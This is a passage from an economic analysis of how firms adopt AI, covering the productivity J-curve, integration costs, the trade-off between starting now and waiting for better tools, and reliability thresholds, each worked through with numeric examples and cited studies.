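Job ads are an imperfect measure of adoption. A firm might give every employee ChatGPT and never mention it in an ad, or advertise for AI skills because it has made no progress with AI. Cities with many remote-capable jobs may also have more AI experts, which would particularly help firms whose work happens on computers. The study controls separately for the city's and the firm's suitability for remote work, but those controls might not remove this combined effect.

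The effect was also considerably stronger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert suggests that remote work suited these firms badly and that they turned to AI to automate some of it. If so, remote work encouraged AI adoption both by preparing firms for AI and by creating a problem they wanted AI to solve.

Firms can also get some of the knowledge they need by hiring experienced people from other firms. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace the movement of AI specialists among over 16,000 American companies. Firms became more productive when they hired AI specialists from companies that had invested heavily in AI. Adjusted for the number of workers, the gain was two to three times as large as the gain from hiring other IT staff.

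Gains were significant when the specialists came from "flat and lean" companies, which have few layers of management and test new products through quick experiments. Hiring from other companies brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think specialists at flat and lean companies learn a wider range of skills, including how to fit AI to a particular business.

The study measures productivity after hiring, so it doesn't show that flat firms adopt generative AI sooner. Most of its data also predate ChatGPT. The results still suggest that experienced people carry some of the knowledge needed to use AI well from one firm to another. During a takeoff lasting months, few people could gain that experience and change jobs, so this would help only a few firms.

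### Firms with good complements may adopt anyway

A well-run company might have skilled staff, organized records and an early subscription to ChatGPT simply because it does most things well. Skilled staff and organized records would then predict AI adoption without making AI more valuable. The same objection applies to the computer studies, since good managers might have both bought computers and given employees more freedom.

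Chatterji and colleagues measured intangible capital in 2021 to make sure that AI adoption hadn't caused the earlier spending, but they don't claim to have ruled out that good management caused both. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's comparison has a similar problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2003 study partly addresses it by looking at changes within each firm, which removes the effect of a firm having always been well run. But a new chief executive who bought computers and also cut waste would still make the computers look more productive than they were.

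The mainframe study is harder to explain by supposing that capable organizations simply adopted everything early, because large banks with sophisticated computer systems were among the last to move to servers. The early movers were mostly engineers, though, who may just have been keener on new computers.

Only the studies of remote work and of hiring try to isolate changes that firms didn't choose freely. Schubert's study of remote work uses pressure from other employers, and also compares occupations within the same firm to control for the firm's general enthusiasm for technology. Wang and colleagues use outside influences on which specialists a firm could hire, such as differences between states in enforcing contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. The results support the view that earlier changes affected AI adoption and that hiring affected productivity. Neither study measures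 how long an unprepared firm would need to catch up, and that length of time matters most for a takeoff.

The theory of complementarity predicts that well-prepared firms will adopt first, because they gain the most. Early adopters are not typical firms, whether preparation makes AI more valuable or is just a sign of good management. The almost fourfold growth in use at OpenAI's early enterprise customers is therefore probably a poor guide to growth at firms that adopt later.

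## The productivity J-curve and what it implies for suppliers' revenue

A firm that reorganizes around a new technology pays for the changes before it benefits from them. Employees who redesign a process or train their colleagues aren't making anything the firm can sell. Accountants usually record their wages as an ordinary expense, even though the firm may use the new process for years. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that national statistics miss much of the intangible capital that this work creates. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are building the capital and too high once they are using it. They call this pattern the productivity J-curve because the error first dips and then rises, like the letter J.

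Suppose a firm uses 100 units of labor and capital a year to make goods worth 100. In year 1 it diverts 5 of those units to redesigning its processes. From year 2 all 100 units are back to making goods, and the new processes add 2 to annual output.

| Year | Measured inputs | Measured output | Processes built | Change in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | |
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 | −5% |
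| 2 | 100 | 102 | 0 | +7.4% |
| 3 | 100 | 102 | 0 | 0% |

In year 1 the firm appears less productive, but it has made goods worth 95 and an asset worth 5. In year 2 output rises by 7 units, and no measured input explains the rise. Five of those units come from people returning to their usual jobs and two from the new processes. If statisticians counted the processes as capital, they would find no change in productivity in any year.

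### The correction to measured growth

An earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), gives the error in measured productivity growth as

g\* − g = Σⱼ (λⱼ/zⱼ − 1) × (zⱼIⱼ/Y) × (gᴵⱼ − gᴷ)

- g\* is the true growth rate of total factor productivity, and g is the measured rate.
- j is a type of capital, such as software, and Σ adds up the errors for all types.
- zⱼ is the price of one unit of measured investment. λⱼ is what that unit is worth to the firm once it is in use, including the training and new processes that go with it and the cost of disruption. λⱼ/zⱼ − 1 is therefore the hidden investment per dollar of measured investment.
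- Iⱼ is the number of units bought in a year and Y is measured output, so zⱼIⱼ/Y is measured investment as a share of output.
- gᴵⱼ is the growth rate of that investment, and gᴷ is the growth rate of the capital stock.

Suppose firms spend 2% of output on software, and each dollar of software comes with $2 of hidden investment. If software investment grows 20% a year while the capital stock grows 10%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 4% while the stock grows 9%, measured growth is 0.2 points too high. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error is zero, however much hidden investment firms make. The error should be small for research and development, because companies have invested in it steadily for decades.

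To estimate hidden investment, the researchers compared companies' stock-market values with their measured assets. In the 2018 version, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on the method, and they attributed the excess over one dollar to hidden capital and adjustment costs. The 2021 article adjusts for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software together, and estimates that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. The 2018 version found that software mattered more than hardware and that its effect was continuing decades after firms began to buy computers.

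This method assumes that share prices are right. If investors overvalue software companies, the method counts the excess as hidden capital, and the correction is too large. The same problem would affect any estimate for AI made from share prices during a boom.

The 2018 version also examined whether AI could explain why American output had grown more slowly since 2010 than between 2000 and 2007. The gap amounted to about $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies' measured investment in AI was $26 to $39 billion in 2016, so to explain the gap, they would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment for each measured dollar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was possible, since earlier research had found even higher ratios for computers. But AI investment had been several times smaller a few years earlier, so it could explain little of the slow growth in those years.

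### American factories that adopted AI

In the example above, the firm loses nothing by redesigning its processes, and only the statistics are wrong. Factories that adopted AI seem to have had real losses too. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, collected with the U.S. Census Bureau. Factories that began using AI had significant productivity losses at first and gains in the medium term. The researchers attribute the losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement".

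Part of the evidence is that factories using AI held more half-finished goods, which can pile up when one step of production changes and the next can't keep pace. The factories also bought more industrial robots and shed workers. The Census Bureau's version of the paper describes the evidence as causal and reports that profitability also fell in the short run.

MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports that early adopters that got through the initial dip later grew faster on average, including in output, revenue and employment. A summary of the study on GovWhitePapers adds that older firms struggled most, especially if they abandoned structured management practices, while younger firms focused on growth adapted better.

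The proviso about getting through the dip matters because a new adopter might give up before then. If ten factories adopt AI, three give up and the other seven grow 10% faster, an eleventh should expect a gain of less than 10%.

A companion paper partly answers the objection that well-run firms adopt AI and would have done well anyway. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more productive factories had been no more likely to use AI. But larger factories and those with structured production management were more likely to use it, so adopters were not typical. In 2021 only 22.8% of factories used any AI, and most of it predated today's language models. An AI model that drafts documents probably disrupts work less than one that changes a production line. Still, the data are four years apart, and a takeoff lasting months could be over before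 factories like these had recovered.

### Adoption and profits at large listed companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) looks for a J-curve among 510 large American companies between 2016 and 2025. Yu, Fleming and colleagues searched each company's annual reports to regulators for paragraphs about AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate the company's adoption from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). Averaged by industry, the ratings broadly agree with the Census Bureau's survey and Ramp's payment data.

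In 2025, 11.4% of the companies had the top rating. The share was 50% among technology companies but 5.7% outside technology and finance, up from 1% in 2022. The table shows how companies' results at each stage differed from results with no current use of AI. The estimates compare each company with itself in other years and adjust for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

| Stage of adoption | Share of companies, 2025 | Net profit margin | Revenue per employee |
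|---|---|---|---|
| No current use | 18.1% | baseline | baseline |
| Exploring | 15.3% | −1.1 points | −4%\* |
| Pilot | 45.2% | −1.7 points | −5%\* |
| In production | 10.0% | +2.8 points | −3% |
| Deeply integrated | 11.4% | +5.7 points\* | −3% |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Profit margins follow a J-shape, although the early dip is too small to distinguish from chance in these figures. The J-shape is clearer outside technology, where margins were 2.7 percentage points lower at the pilot stage and 12.6 points higher after deep integration, but only about twenty of those companies had the top rating. When Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the dip at the pilot stage shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

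Revenue per employee shows no recovery. It was lower at the early stages of adoption, and deep adopters did no better than companies without AI. Yu and colleagues conclude that AI had not produced meaningful productivity gains. But revenue per employee is a crude measure. If a company replaced an outside law firm with AI, its profit would rise while its revenue and headcount stayed the same.

These correlations can't show that AI caused the profits. Profitable companies can more easily afford AI, and good management might lead to both AI adoption and profits, as it might have with computers. Companies may also adopt AI because they expect sales to rise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge all these problems.

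To get the top rating, a company must present AI as central to its strategy and financial performance. A company whose AI project has failed is unlikely to write that, so the top group may be profitable partly because the scale tends to exclude such companies. Regulators punish misleading statements, which discourages companies from exaggerating their use of AI, but companies can still leave out AI they use. Apple, which has offered the Siri voice assistant since 2011, received the lowest rating in every year.

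The J-shape also doesn't show whether companies now running pilots will reach the profitable stage. In 2025, about 85% of the banks were at the pilot stage, 8% had AI in production, and none had integrated it deeply.

### Suppliers receive their money during the dip

The J-curve describes the productivity of firms that buy a technology, while AI labor revenue depends on how much they pay for it. Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and capital spending, probably because most companies rent AI from developers and cloud providers and record the fees as running costs. The fees reduce the customer's profit in the same year and immediately count as revenue for the supplier.

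Suppose a company with revenue of $1 billion normally makes a profit of $110 million. It starts a pilot that costs $27 million in the first year and brings in nothing. The company pays $7 million of that to an AI developer and spends the other $20 million on consultants and its own staff. Its profit margin falls from 11% to 8.3%, while the developer's revenue rises by $7 million.

The J-curve formula suggests that suppliers' sales grow fastest when their customers' productivity growth is most understated. The understatement is greatest when investment is growing much faster than the capital stock, and if suppliers' sales rise in line with investment, they also grow fastest then. American factories similarly installed electric motors rapidly for two decades before their output per hour rose sharply in the 1920s.

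By the time measured productivity rises, investment growth has slowed. This hurts a supplier that sells equipment once, but AI developers also charge for continued use. An insurer that has finished redesigning its claims process still pays for every claim that AI handles, much as factories kept paying for electricity after buying their motors. An AI developer can therefore earn money from customers' experiments while measured productivity dips and from regular use afterwards.

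Weak productivity figures are poor evidence that developers' revenue must grow slowly, and fast revenue growth is equally poor evidence that customers are already benefiting.

### When the dip limits sales

Customers must be willing and able to keep paying before they see results. In the first example, the firm spends 5 and then gains 2 a year, so it recovers its costs after two and a half years of higher output. A finance department that wants its money back within a year would refuse the project. If most firms followed that rule, developers could sell AI only for work that needs very little reorganization.

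Some companies can afford the dip more easily than others. The median net profit margin in Yu and colleagues' data was 11%, so a fall of 2.7 percentage points would cost a typical company about a quarter of its profit. In a quarter of cases the margin was 6% or less, and the same fall would cost such a company at least 45% of its profit. The companies in the data are some of the largest in America, and smaller firms often have less money in reserve.

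Businesses backed by venture capital spend far more on AI per employee than others, and many of them pay with investors' money. If investors became more cautious, these businesses might have to cut their AI spending even if it was about to pay off. They could cut it quickly because many have no long-term contract with a developer, whereas a factory owner who regretted buying motors had already paid for them.

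Investors can also sustain AI spending before it produces results. Yu and colleagues mention Allbirds, a shoe company whose share price rose more than 600% after it announced that it would rebrand as "NewBird AI". A company rewarded this way has little reason to wait for proof that AI is profitable, but the investor money could disappear as quickly as it came.

When a company cancels a pilot, the developer loses the pilot fees and the revenue from regular use that might have followed. Suppose 100 companies each pay $1 million a year for a pilot and would pay $10 million a year for regular use. If 50 of them go on to regular use and the rest cancel, the developer's annual revenue rises from $100 million to $500 million. If only 20 go on, it rises to $200 million. The 30 additional cancellations reduce later revenue by $300 million a year, although those companies were paying only $30 million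 a year for their pilots.

A software takeoff would make it harder for customers to get proof of returns before buying. New models would arrive every few weeks, and hardly any firm would have a full year's results from one of them before the takeoff ended. Firms would have to decide based on experience with older models, short tests or fear of falling behind competitors. Customers who insisted on proven returns would mostly buy after the takeoff.

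### If the gains never come

Poor results may also mean that AI is worth less than its buyers hoped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention this possibility in the 2018 version, citing the economist Robert Gordon, who doubted the promise of recent technology in general. A firm that has spent $5 million on a useful new process can have the same first-year accounts as one that has wasted $5 million. Anyone who believes in the J-curve can interpret both expenses as investment for years, unless they say in advance when the gains should appear.

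In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of generative AI that found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments at workplaces. Gains were generally lower still in studies of AI that firms had introduced on their own initiative. They may shrink because firms haven't yet reorganized, as the J-curve implies. But the trials may also exaggerate what AI can do in an ordinary job, because more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

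A firm's overall gains may also be small because its staff use AI very little. If they use it for 4% of their working hours and it makes them 25% more productive in those hours, the firm's output rises by only 1%. AI could be very useful in such a firm, and the firm might not be going through a productivity dip.

The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to follow firms for several years after they adopt AI, including those that abandon it. If the J-curve is right, firms that adopted in 2023 should recover before those that adopted in 2025. If AI is worth less than its buyers hoped, neither group will improve much, even after reorganizing. The manufacturing study comes closest to this test, and its results favor the J-curve, but only for industrial AI.

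Researchers would also need to know how much time firms spend redesigning work and retraining staff. The J-curve predicts later gains only for firms that have made this investment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that traditional companies often changed their organization very little, even when individual workers became more productive. Such companies have few hidden assets that could raise output later. A company with many branches could test the effect of reorganization by giving every branch the same AI tools and redesigning the work in a randomly chosen half.

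AI developers could share their records of how long customers stay. If customers who began in 2024 are still increasing their use in 2027 without discounts, they probably find AI worth the money. If many of them try AI for two years and then leave, a large part of developers' current revenue comes from experiments, and that revenue will fall once too few new customers arrive to replace them.

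## The cost of fitting AI into a firm, and the reasons to wait

Much of what a firm spends before it benefits from AI goes to integration, which means connecting the AI to the firm's data and software, getting it through internal reviews, and changing people's work to suit it. A firm may delay this spending even if it is sure AI would be profitable, because next year's tools may make integration cheaper.

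### From purchase to daily use

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to handle car claims. The head of claims first needs a budget. Amodei, whose company sells Claude Code, gave Patel the example of a large firm adopting it with a $50 million budget and 3,000 developers. If both figures describe one firm and one year, the tool would cost about $1,400 per developer per month, close to what employers pay for their heaviest Claude Code users. Amodei may have chosen the figures loosely, but their size may help explain why such a budget takes time to approve.

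Amodei also told Patel that startups take up Claude Code many months before a large food company would, although any developer can set it up easily. He said many large firms shorten their usual purchasing process because they find the tool so productive. Amodei has an interest in blaming slow sales on customers' procedures rather than on his product. Patel suspected that people often blame slow adoption when a model can't do the job.

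The insurer's legal, risk and compliance staff would review the project next. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) studied 51 successful AI deployments and found that departments like these, together with human resources, were the most frequent source of resistance, at 35%, compared with 23% for the employees who would use the AI. These departments can hold up a project that top executives support. They have little to gain from approving it, and colleagues may blame them if something goes wrong.

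Adapting to security rules can take even longer. One large American bank in the study banned software that ran outside its own network, which ruled out cloud AI models. The bank changed the rule and built a system that replaces the names, account numbers and amounts in a customer's message with fake ones before sending it to a cloud model. The model identifies the customer's request, and the bank restores the real details before it replies.

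Employees sometimes avoid these reviews. A semiconductor manufacturer found its staff using 1,500 or 1,600 different AI tools, many of which it had never approved. Developers can earn subscription income from unapproved tools without waiting for lawyers, but an employee can't connect such a tool to the insurer's claims system.

The agent needs policies, past claims and repair prices to decide claims, and different teams may keep these in separate systems. Pereira and colleagues found data scattered this way in 59% of the deployments they could assess, and only 6% had data fully ready for AI. Language models often helped to clean up the data, so poor records slowed these projects but didn't stop them. Ready-made agents can still fail on a firm's own data. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants* reports that the retailer Fnac tested models from OpenAI and Google for customer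 support. The agents kept mixing up serial numbers until another AI company, AI21 Labs, helped.

The insurer must also decide what the agent may do. Letting an agent pay claims is riskier than letting it read them, because it needs permission to move money. According to ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), managers have to decide which systems an agent can use, when a person must approve its actions and who is accountable if something breaks. In a small trial, staff can watch the agent, but a wider deployment needs formal rules.

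Finally, people's work has to change. A translation company's first attempt to use AI for recruiting failed partly because managers expected AI to repair a bad process. Before trying again, they mapped the whole process and fixed it. At a logistics company that automated its invoices, experienced staff reviewed thousands of the AI's results on top of their normal work and explained every mistake. Until the insurer has done all this, it pays the AI developer for little more than tests.

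### What 51 successful deployments involved

Pereira and colleagues studied 51 cases from 41 organizations in seven countries. They included only systems that had been in regular use for at least three months, had produced a measured benefit, and could be extended to other teams in the firm. They interviewed executives and project leaders and collected company documents, but relied mainly on the interviewees' accounts. Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses measure the benefits of AI.

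When the researchers asked what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers were about change management, data quality or process redesign. Interviewees consistently called the technology the easiest part. Pereira and colleagues conclude that most of the money also went to things other than the AI model, but they publish no breakdown of costs, and the hardest part of a project isn't necessarily the most expensive.

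They also give examples of how long deployments took instead of an average.

| Deployment | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Recruiting at a translation company | About 1 month to build, after an earlier failure |
| Invoice processing at a logistics company | 8 weeks |
| Moving old code to a new system at a financial technology company | Weeks for the first business units; the original estimate was 18 months |
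| Customer support at a technology company | 6 months |
| Customer support at a major bank | Several years |

Pereira and colleagues think that differences between organizations, not between AI models, explain why similar projects can take weeks or years. Their main example is the contrast between the last two rows. But a bank's support agent handles account details under federal rules, so the bank's task was probably harder as well as slower. In 42% of the deployments, the firm could have swapped its AI model for another without loss. This shows only that several models of the time were good enough. A much better model might still have shortened the work.

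The study leaves out failed and unfinished projects, which makes deployment look cheaper and quicker than it is. In 61% of the cases, the firm had an earlier AI project that failed, and the reported returns usually exclude that project's cost. A project that started in 2024 and needed three years could not have been included. The study also cannot show what causes success. Every project whose method the researchers could identify proceeded in small steps, but the failed projects may have done the same.

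The firms that Pereira and colleagues studied were also working with weaker models than those on sale in late 2026. The paper gives its data collection period as August 2025 to February 2026 in one passage and August 2024 to January 2025 in another, but this is true of either period. Only a fifth of the deployments used agents that completed tasks without human intervention.

### Slow and fast growth at Salesforce

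Some customers of the software company Salesforce are still at an early stage of adopting AI agents. Salesforce's Agentforce lets firms run these agents on their customer records. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* puts Agentforce's annual recurring revenue at about $1.2 billion, but Salesforce's partners, which help customers use its products, had not seen a similar surge. In a survey by TD Cowen, an investment bank, a third of the partners reported strong interest in Agentforce. Another 56% expected interest but said that customers needed time. Customers complained about their own data and the product's immaturity.

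More recent figures are stronger. MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that Salesforce's AI product bookings in the quarter ending October 31, 2026 were 180% higher than a year earlier. Customers used nearly 150% more of the credits that pay for certain AI services than in the previous quarter. Salesforce counted 7.2 billion units of work by its agents in the October quarter, almost half of the total to date, but the count now includes two more products.

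The use of credits is better evidence of adoption than bookings, because a customer can order a product and never use it. Both sets of reports could be true if customers spent two years preparing and then began to use agents heavily within a few months. That pattern would fit the view that integration delays adoption but doesn't permanently limit it. The partners' weak sales could also mean that customers had learned to install agents without outside help.

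### Engineers sent by AI developers

AI developers now do some of the integration themselves by sending forward deployed engineers, who build AI systems while working inside a customer's business. Early in 2026 OpenAI had about 60 such engineers, according to The Decoder. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of initial investment and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that a second purchase in July brought the Deployment Company's staff to hundreds.

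A typical project starts with a search for the tasks where AI would be most valuable. The engineers and the customer's managers choose a few, and the engineers then build and test the system and connect it to the customer's data and controls. Anthropic has founded a similar company with investment firms, and Fortune (2026) says they committed about $1.5 billion to it. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), the company will serve mid-sized firms, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to install advanced AI.

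Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reports a Barron's estimate, based on LinkedIn data and recent acquisitions, that the two developers had 800 embedded engineers between them in mid-November. That is very few for companies of their size. If each project took ten engineers nine months and the customer then paid $1 million a year for AI, 800 engineers could complete 80 projects in nine months and add $80 million to annual revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October. Even if each contract were a hundred times larger, the engineers would add only $8 billion in nine months. Most customers must therefore be installing AI themselves, hiring consultants, or using it in ways that need little integration.

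Developers are also training outsiders. Anthropic plans to train 10,000 forward deployed engineers by the end of 2027, and OpenAI aims to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of 2026. At the rate in the example, 10,000 engineers could complete 1,000 projects in nine months. The 300,000 consultants could complete 30,000 projects in that time, but only if certification made them as capable as experienced engineers, which seems unlikely.

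Investment analysts disagree about the motive for this hiring. Luke Morison of Canaccord Genuity told Barron's that deployment is a primary bottleneck to AI adoption. Emma Rowand of Activant Capital thinks developers are racing to make customers dependent on them before AI models become interchangeable. The revenue figures don't resolve the disagreement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter and credited earlier investments. But Anthropic, which has put less effort into these engineers than OpenAI has, already gets about 80% of its revenue from enterprises.

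### When a deployment pays for itself

Suppose the insurer's claims team costs $10 million a year, and an AI agent could take over work that accounts for $4 million of that. The insurer would pay the developer $1 million a year to run the agent, so it would save $3 million a year. Integration would cost $3 million and take nine months, during which the insurer would save nothing. It would then need 12 months of savings to recover the integration cost, so it would break even 21 months after starting.

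Each additional month of integration delays payback by a month, as does each additional $250,000 of cost. If the insurer had first spent six months and $1.5 million on a failed attempt, it would break even 33 months after that attempt began. A lower price for AI makes much less difference, since even if the developer charged nothing, payback would take 18 months instead of 21.

The savings also depend on what happens to the staff. Fewer jobs were the main outcome in 45% of the deployments that Pereira and colleagues studied. In the others, firms moved people to different work, avoided hiring or kept their staff as they were. If the insurer kept its whole claims team and had no other work for them, the agent would just add $1 million to its annual costs.

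### When waiting pays more

The insurer could also wait a year for tools that are easier to install. The table compares its gains over the next 36 months, without discounting later savings. Each gain is $250,000 for every month of use, minus the cost of integration.

| Choice | Integration cost | Integration time | Months of use | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | $3 million | 9 months | 27 | $3.75 million |
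| Wait a year for better tools | $1.5 million | 4 months | 20 | $3.5 million |
| Wait a year for much better tools | $0.75 million | 2 months | 22 | $4.75 million |

Waiting a year costs the insurer 12 months of savings, or $3 million. The better tools reduce the integration cost by $1.5 million and bring five additional months of savings, worth $1.25 million, so waiting leaves the insurer $250,000 behind. The much better tools reduce the cost by $2.25 million and bring seven additional months, worth $1.75 million, so waiting leaves it $1 million ahead. Fast progress in AI can therefore delay purchases, because the more a firm expects tools to improve by next year, the less reason it has to install this year's.

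How long should the insurer wait if tools keep improving? Suppose the cost and the time of integration both halve every H months, and the insurer knows this. If it waits t months, the wait and the integration together cost it, in millions of dollars,

0.25t + 5.25 × 2^(−t/H)

The first term is the savings lost by waiting. The 5.25 is today's integration cost of $3 million plus nine months of lost savings. The total is lowest when t = H × log₂(14.6/H). If H is above 14.6 months, the insurer should start at once.

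| Cost and time of integration halve every | Best wait | AI in daily use after |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 9 months |
| 12 months | 3.3 months | 10.8 months |
| 6 months | 7.7 months | 11.4 months |
| 3 months | 6.8 months | 8.7 months |
| 1 month | 3.9 months | 4.5 months |

The insurer's best wait is never more than about eight months, however fast the tools improve. Because integration is quicker after the wait, the agent goes into daily use at most three months later than if the insurer started now. If progress is very fast, waiting puts the agent into use sooner than starting now would. Waiting could therefore reduce developers' revenue during a takeoff of about six months, but in this example it can't keep revenue down for years.

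A real insurer wouldn't know the rate of improvement, and might keep waiting for improvements that never came. Some parts of integration may not get faster. If regulators took six months to review any new claims process, better tools would not shorten that review, so the insurer would have less reason to wait for them. The calculation also leaves open whether AI could do much of the integration itself. If it could, rapid halving would be more plausible.

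### Reasons to start now

Firms also learn by installing AI. A technology company in the study by Pereira and colleagues built a sales assistant in months because it already had an AI platform for customer support. In each new project, the bank can reuse its system for removing customers' details.

This experience is worth less when tools improve quickly. Suppose one completed project would halve the insurer's integration cost and time on later ones. That would be worth about $2.6 million per later project with today's tools, but about $0.6 million with the much better tools from the first table, because integration would already be cheap. The insurer would then need two later projects to make up for the $1 million it lost by not waiting.

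Some preparation stays useful whichever AI tools a firm later buys. Next year's agent will still need clean claims records and written procedures, but it may not need the software that links this year's agent to an old database. The insurer could put its records and procedures in order now and wait to buy an agent. It would then be ready to adopt AI quickly, but the developer would earn nothing from the insurer until it bought one.

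**Competitors.** An insurance services company in the study cut the time it took to draft contracts from weeks to four hours, and a partner at the investment firm that owns it said this won deals it might otherwise have lost. If waiting a year would cost the company more than $1 million in profit from lost business, it should start now even if it expects much better tools. Fear of competitors can also lead firms to buy AI they have no good use for. ITPro reports that tools approved for such reasons now face closer scrutiny, and that firms have quietly dropped some AI projects. Developers may lose the revenue from such purchases.

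Billing by use lets a firm begin without a large contract, and 73% of the deployments that Pereira and colleagues studied deliberately started small. Suppose the insurer began with windscreen claims, which make up a tenth of the work the agent could do. If integration took two months and cost a tenth as much as full integration, the insurer would risk $300,000 and break even after 14 months instead of 21.

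But billing by use makes only the AI cheaper to try, and much of the integration cost may not shrink on a smaller project. The security team has to examine the agent's access to the claims system whether the agent handles a tenth of the claims or all of them. If $1 million of the $3 million were fixed, integration for windscreen claims would cost $1.2 million, and payback would take 50 months. The project would then make sense only as a first step towards handling other claims. The developer would gain a customer early, but that customer would at first pay about $100,000 a year instead of $1 million.

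## Reliability and the cost of checking AI work

An AI agent that handles nine out of ten insurance claims correctly can still cost the insurer more than its own staff do. Someone usually has to check all ten claims to find the wrong one, and a missed error may cost far more than the work.

### When AI is cheaper than a person

The expected cost of giving a task to AI is

a + v + (1 − p) × [d·r + (1 − d)·L]

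- a is the price of the AI's work on the task.
- v is the cost of checking the result.
- p is the AI's success rate.
- d is the share of errors that the check catches.
- r is the cost of redoing a failed task.
- L is the loss from an error that slips through.

The firm pays a and v on every task. When the AI fails, the firm either catches the error and pays r, or misses it and loses L. AI saves money if the total is below w, the cost of having a person do the task. Solving for p gives the reliability threshold, the success rate above which AI is cheaper:

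p = 1 − (w − a − v) / [d·r + (1 − d)·L]

Suppose a person handles a claim for $100, while an AI does it for $2 and succeeds 90% of the time. Checking the AI's work costs $20 per claim and catches 80% of errors, and each caught error costs $100 to redo. If a missed error costs $1,000, the average error costs $280 (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000), and the expected cost per claim is $50 (2 + 20 + 0.1 × 280). If a missed error costs $10,000, the average error costs $2,080 and the expected cost per claim rises to $230. The AI costs less than the person only if its success rate is above about 72% in the first case and 96% in the second.

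When errors are costly, better checking lowers the threshold much more than cheaper AI does. In the $10,000 case, catching 90% of errors instead of 80% would lower the threshold to 93%, while making the AI free would lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The formula leaves out human mistakes. If staff make an unnoticed $10,000 mistake on one claim in a hundred, having a person do or redo a claim costs $200 on average, including the cost of mistakes. The threshold then falls to about 92%, so a firm that assumes its staff make no mistakes will wait too long to adopt AI.

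Once errors are rare enough, checking AI work costs more than it saves. The insurer should stop checking when the AI's accuracy passes about 97% if a missed error costs $1,000, or 99.75% if it costs $10,000.

### Why a small gain can open a whole category of work

The table shows how large the loss from a missed error can be before AI stops being cheaper than a person. The other costs are the same as before.

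| Success rate | Largest loss from a missed error |
|---|---|
| 90% | $3,500 |
| 95% | $7,400 |
| 98% | $19,100 |
| 99% | $38,600 |
| 99.9% | $389,600 |

Raising reliability from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, which doubles the loss per error that the firm can risk. Tasks with similar costs cross the threshold together. In the $10,000 case, AI costs $126 per claim at 95% reliability and $84 at 97%. An insurer that knew these figures would give AI none of the claims at 95% and all of them at 97%.

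Higher reliability also raises the maximum price a developer could charge. In the $10,000 case, AI saves the insurer money at prices up to $2 when p is 96.25% and up to $59 when p is 99%. Competition between developers would probably keep the price well below this maximum.

Different kinds of work have different thresholds and would cross them at different times, so growth in total revenue could look smooth even if each kind of work switched to AI suddenly.

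### Long tasks and compounding errors

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time (0.99^20). It would need to get 99.8% of steps right to reach the 96% threshold. This calculation assumes mistakes are independent and any mistake causes the task to fail. If the 99% agent noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, it would complete about 90% of the tasks.

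METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer. It gives models tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's 50% and 80% time horizons, which are the task lengths, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, so the 80% horizon was about one-eleventh of the 50% horizon. Length is only one of the things that make a task hard, so the model failed some short tasks and completed some long ones.

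Extending the same curve to a 96% success rate gives a horizon of about one minute. Extrapolating that far is unreliable because a few badly specified tasks could determine the result. But it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to AI performance on work in which errors are expensive.

The newest horizons are much longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These are presumably 50% horizons, the measure METR usually reports first. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

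On the curve for Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is eight doublings longer than the 96% horizon. If newer models have a similar gap, AI would take about 29 months at the present pace to reach 96% reliability on a task it completes half the time today. Even if a takeoff shortened the doubling time to one month, this would take eight months. High-stakes work could therefore become profitable for AI only after a short takeoff had ended. The gap may narrow, though, if developers work on reliability rather than longer tasks.

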